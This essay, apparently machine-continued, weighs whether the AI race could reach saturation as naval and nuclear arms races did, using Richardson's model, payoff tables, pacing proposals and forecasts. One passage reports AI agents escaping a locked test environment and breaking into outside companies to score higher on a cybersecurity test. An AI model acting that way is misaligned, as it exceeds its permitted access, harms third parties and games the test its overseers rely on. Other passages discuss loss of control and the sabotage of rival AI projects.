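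The blogger Martin Alderson expects the opposite problem, that demand for computing will exceed what companies can build, and Sevilla's estimate supports that view for now. Neither Evans nor Alderson gives a date by which revenue would have to arrive. Which of them is right depends on whether AI becomes as useful in other jobs as it has in programming.

Revenue also makes the AI competition harder to exhaust than a naval race. Battleships earned nothing, so taxes had to cover their cost, and in 1914 Germany's chancellor could refuse Tirpitz the money. AI developers sell what they build, and their costs restrain them only when customers or investors stop paying. If that happened, the weaker companies would probably fail first, and the survivors could buy their chips cheaply. A government that wanted the lead for military reasons might also pay to keep the work going.

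## Whether rivals could reach a level of AI capability they treat as enough

For the AI competition to saturate, a company or government would have to decide that it had enough capability, as the United States decided in 1967 that it had enough missile launchers. A shortage of chips or money would not be saturation, because developers would still buy more if they could. No leading developer has announced a level of capability it would treat as enough. Whether such a level could exist depends on how much a better model is worth to its owner, and experts disagree widely about that. Some expect successive improvements to bring smaller benefits, as increases in bomb size did, while others think a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world.

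### The dispute over the term "AI arms race"

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armed forces were spending too little on AI to be in an arms race. He cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. By contrast, Germany's naval budget doubled during its race with Britain. He also thought AI was more like electricity than a weapon, since it is a general-purpose technology that armies can use in many ways without racing over it. He still worried that fear of falling behind would push armed forces into using AI before they had tested it properly.

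Others treat advanced AI as a potentially decisive weapon. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as examples of the thinking they oppose. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared AI's effect on geopolitics to that of nuclear weapons.

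Scharre's budget figure measures who pays for AI, and companies pay for most of it. An army can use a model that customers paid to develop, so AI could have a large military effect even if the military budget for it is small.

A different argument supports his conclusion better. In an arms race, each side must respond to the other. American companies clearly respond to one another, but Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. For now, the competition is a commercial race that some governments treat as an arms race.

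Racing a rival who is hardly competing can be expensive. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives two American examples. Scientists pushed for the atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, intelligence analysts had counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones.

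The engineer Missy Cummings warns that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily, which could lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not exist. A state that overestimates its rival will also keep competing past the point where it would otherwise have stopped.

### Whether better models will stop mattering

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for diminishing returns. It distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them and from people using those products. It argues that use spreads only as fast as organisations can change. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it.

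In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies, and that being first to invent it matters much less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading industrial power by spreading machine tools and training many engineers to use them.

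If Ding is right, a country a year behind at the frontier has lost little, and it would gain more by helping its hospitals and factories use the models they already have than by catching up. In Richardson's equations, the reaction terms k and l would be close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor add that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. They expect AI to forecast elections little better than trained people can, because elections are so unpredictable.

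The idea of "enough" capability makes most sense for tasks without an opponent. Once a model translates contracts without errors, a better model would not improve the translations. But a defender whose model finds most of the weaknesses in its own network is safe only until an attacker gets a better model, just as a battleship's armour was enough only until somebody built a bigger gun. Military and intelligence work consists largely of contests like this, so a government could easily have all the AI capability it needs to collect taxes and still need more for intelligence.

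Adoption is also fastest among AI developers, whose use of AI matters most to the race. Amodei says that models could barely program four years ago and now write most of the code at the companies that build them. Developers could use new models to help build the next ones without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise.

### Whether any lead would be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, could be decisive in war. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades crushed a large army.

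A short lead could be worth that much if AI speeds up all other research. Rendall and colleagues quote the researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a country two years ahead would have a lead equal to about twenty years of progress at the normal rate.

On this view, no fixed level of capability is enough, because only the gap between rivals matters. A state that is ahead would lose its lead by stopping, while one that is behind would risk conquest. A superintelligence might also help its owner find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile defence. That would remove the assurance of retaliation that lets nuclear powers treat an arsenal as enough.

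According to Rendall and colleagues, sceptics including Scharre and the political scientist James Fearon think weapons would change much more slowly than software, because even a brilliant idea has to get through procurement and production. Fearon also thinks that simple countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it brings much advantage.

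Fearon's argument is the most promising basis for sufficiency in AI. If a country can still retaliate, nobody can conquer it, however far behind it falls. It would then need only enough AI to hide its submarines and protect its command systems, and could ignore whatever else its rival built. But the nuclear record gives little reason to think governments would stop there. In the 1980s both superpowers kept building more accurate missiles although neither could have escaped retaliation. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make leaders quick to shoot in a crisis.

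### Sabotage and loss of control

Fear of sabotage might stop the competition even if no rival is satisfied with its AI capability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed one way this could happen, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project. It could start by spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power stations or cooling systems, and finally bomb the data centres. Because every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence.

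Data centres make good targets, since they are large, easy to find and far more expensive to build than to damage. But deterrence by sabotage requires a state to recognise a dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas under assured destruction a government only had to notice that nuclear weapons had gone off. The most visible sign of such a project, a large data centre, is becoming less useful. Anthropic's recent progress has come mainly from better algorithms, which do not show up in satellite photographs.

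Sabotage also tends to delay programmes rather than end them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put far more money and people into a secret bomb programme. A government that expected attacks on its data centres could scatter them or build them underground. It might also retaliate, and the governments most likely to be involved have nuclear weapons.

Even without sabotage, a state might hold back because winning would be too dangerous. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence: a rival may win, the race may cause a war, and humans may lose control of the resulting AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing is self-defeating, because a superintelligence powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also be powerful enough to provoke war or escape control.

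Whether that would be enough to stop a race depends on how large leaders think the danger is. Suppose a state values winning at 100, losing at −100 and a loss of control, which would harm everybody, at −1,000. If both rivals hold back, each scores zero. If r is the chance of losing control, a state that races alone can expect 100(1 − r) − 1,000r, so it gains only if r is below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If two equal rivals both race, each is as likely to win as to lose, so those gains and losses cancel out and each can expect −1,000r.

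| Chance of losing control, one racing | Chance of losing control, both racing | Race alone | Hold back while the rival races | Both race | What each side does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | +45 | −145 | −100 | races, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 20% | −65 | −235 | −200 | copies the rival |
| 15% | 30% | −65 | −235 | −300 | holds back, whatever the rival does |

With the lowest risks, both states race and end up worse off than if neither had, a prisoner's dilemma that only an enforceable agreement can solve. With the middle set, each would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it is the real situation. A state stops without a promise from anyone only in the bottom row, where it must believe that the danger is high and that a second racer makes it much worse.

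Current behaviour fits the top two rows better than the bottom one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this forced the company to pause its model training. Altman later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development." So a scare by itself stopped one developer, but only briefly, and its competitors did not stop. By comparison, the Admiralty's suspension of battleship orders in 1886, over the danger from torpedoes, lasted about three years.

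### Customers and extra rivals

AI models earn money for their owners, as battleships never did, and better ones may help to build their successors. Richardson's model shows how much that could matter. In the earlier example, two countries settled at 20 units of arms each because fatigue (a = 1) outweighed their reaction to each other (k = 0.5). Now suppose that each unit also brings in s more units a year, through sales or through help with research. The equation becomes

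dx/dt = ky − (a − s)x + g

and two identical rivals settle at g / (a − s − k). With g = 10 as before, they settle at 33 units if s is 0.2 and at 100 if s is 0.4. If s is 0.5 or more, they never settle. A modest return on each unit can therefore turn a race that would have stopped into one that does not.

Customers have raised the return on more capable models. The price of any given level of performance falls so quickly that they could save a great deal by staying with last year's models, yet Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. This counts against the view that frontier capability has already stopped mattering. But the return could fall if firms found that older models did everything they needed, and developers would then have a commercial reason to slow down. This seems the most plausible route to saturation in AI, and it is the one least related to war.

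The number of competitors matters too. The naval race ended when France conceded Britain's lead in the 1860s, but if one AI company gave up, the others would carry on. An agreement also becomes more fragile with each extra member. If each party has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 per cent with two parties and only 53 per cent with six. But having several close rivals also makes it harder for anyone to build up a decisive lead.

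### Whether AI can improve AI

The return from research is harder to measure than the return from customers. METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast.

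Much of that help could be with routine work. Models still do badly at research tasks that depend on judgement, such as designing evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful.

If AI did a share f of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, progress would be 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. A 1.7-fold speed-up would require AI to do only about 41 per cent of the work, which could consist of writing code and running experiments. A tenfold speed-up would require 90 per cent, which would be hard to reach unless AI also took over much of the judgement about what to try. Experiments also take time to run on chips, however capable the researcher is.

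METR's estimate is therefore consistent with people supplying most of the important ideas. As long as they do, the return from self-improvement has a limit, and the argument that no lead is ever enough depends more on what AI may do soon than on what it does now.

### The pacing proposals

If each competitor gains by racing but all are worse off when everyone races, only an agreement will stop the race. Employees of the leading AI companies relied on this reasoning in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter published on 28 July 2026 and reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,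 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, and they were asking for the means to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

The letter is evidence against saturation, because competitors who had reached a level they considered enough would stop without help. The signers believed that each company would carry on because the next step was still worth taking, even if all of them would be better off waiting. Britain, the United States and Japan were in much the same position over battleships in 1921.

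Amodei went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a five-part law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

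The speed limit could be a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successor. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days. METR's latest doubling time for AI's time horizon is about 110 days, so that wait would last roughly half to four-fifths of a doubling. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, about an eighth of a doubling.

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic has also moved the training of its next model from November to January to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it was more voluntary than OpenAI's pause after its agents broke out. But Anthropic only postponed the training, and Amodei warned that a single company's defection would be enough to endanger the public.

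Amodei's aims also rule out a level of AI capability that rival countries could each treat as enough. He wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to deny China advanced chips and remote use of data centres. A country that insists on staying ahead cannot stop at a fixed level, because its target rises whenever its rival advances.

In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe and asked the companies to negotiate a framework that outsiders could verify. Verification would be harder than it was for warships or missile silos. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is difficult to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Inspectors could count chips, but a limit on chips would not stop developers from finding better algorithms.

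The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not ask anyone to slow down. The Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, may pass something stricter. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek he expects the administration to veto it.

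### China's position

China's government says it does not want a race and will not slow down. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). She pointed to China's plans for a world AI cooperation organisation. In September Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called on companies to slow frontier development, and Amodei argued that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance.

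Chinese officials acknowledge the dangers. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that the minister of state security published an essay that same weekend on six risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Later in September, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments held their first AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). China's ambassador, Xie Feng, called for the two countries to install "guardrails and brakes" together, according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). An incident channel helps rivals manage an accident but does not limit what either builds.

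On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount." He wanted regulators to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026).

Chinese commentators have a reason to be suspicious of American proposals. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, quotes experts who think Americans on both sides of the argument over slowing AI want to contain China. One side would slow down while keeping chips from China, and the other would press ahead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Germany's leaders distrusted Britain's offers before 1914 for much the same reason.

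None of this shows that China has in mind a level of AI capability it would treat as enough. Its emphasis on development and wide use fits Ding's theory, under which the frontier matters less, but a country that is behind, short of advanced chips and hoping to catch up would probably say the same thing. For decades, China's nuclear policy looked like a settled belief in sufficiency, until its stockpile began to grow.

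### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the competition to speed up sharply unless somebody decides to slow it. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier Daniel Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

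Their main reason is the 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4 per cent. They then estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match the speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
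| Extending the growth in AI's help with software research per point of measured capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending how much more productive staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

The methods are not independent, because most depend on what one company and its evaluators reported about a few months of work. The full model gives the earliest date partly because it allows for AI further speeding up its own development. A typical run also assumes that AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026, and the date would be later if AI's taste was worse. The date also moved later when the group kept only the runs that matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

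Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace predicted in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. By November, however, they judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

The 2027 forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group does not expect developers to reach a level of capability they treat as enough. It wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. It fears that companies could not align such a system in time and that China could steal the method for training it.

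In 2025 Ege Erdil, an economist of AI who used to work at Epoch AI, thought that full automation was still decades away. He argued that software cannot get far ahead of hardware, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and that AI still lacked abilities, such as working coherently over long periods, that would take much more computing power to develop. On his account, bottlenecks would hold AI back while demand for it kept growing, so the race would slow without reaching saturation.
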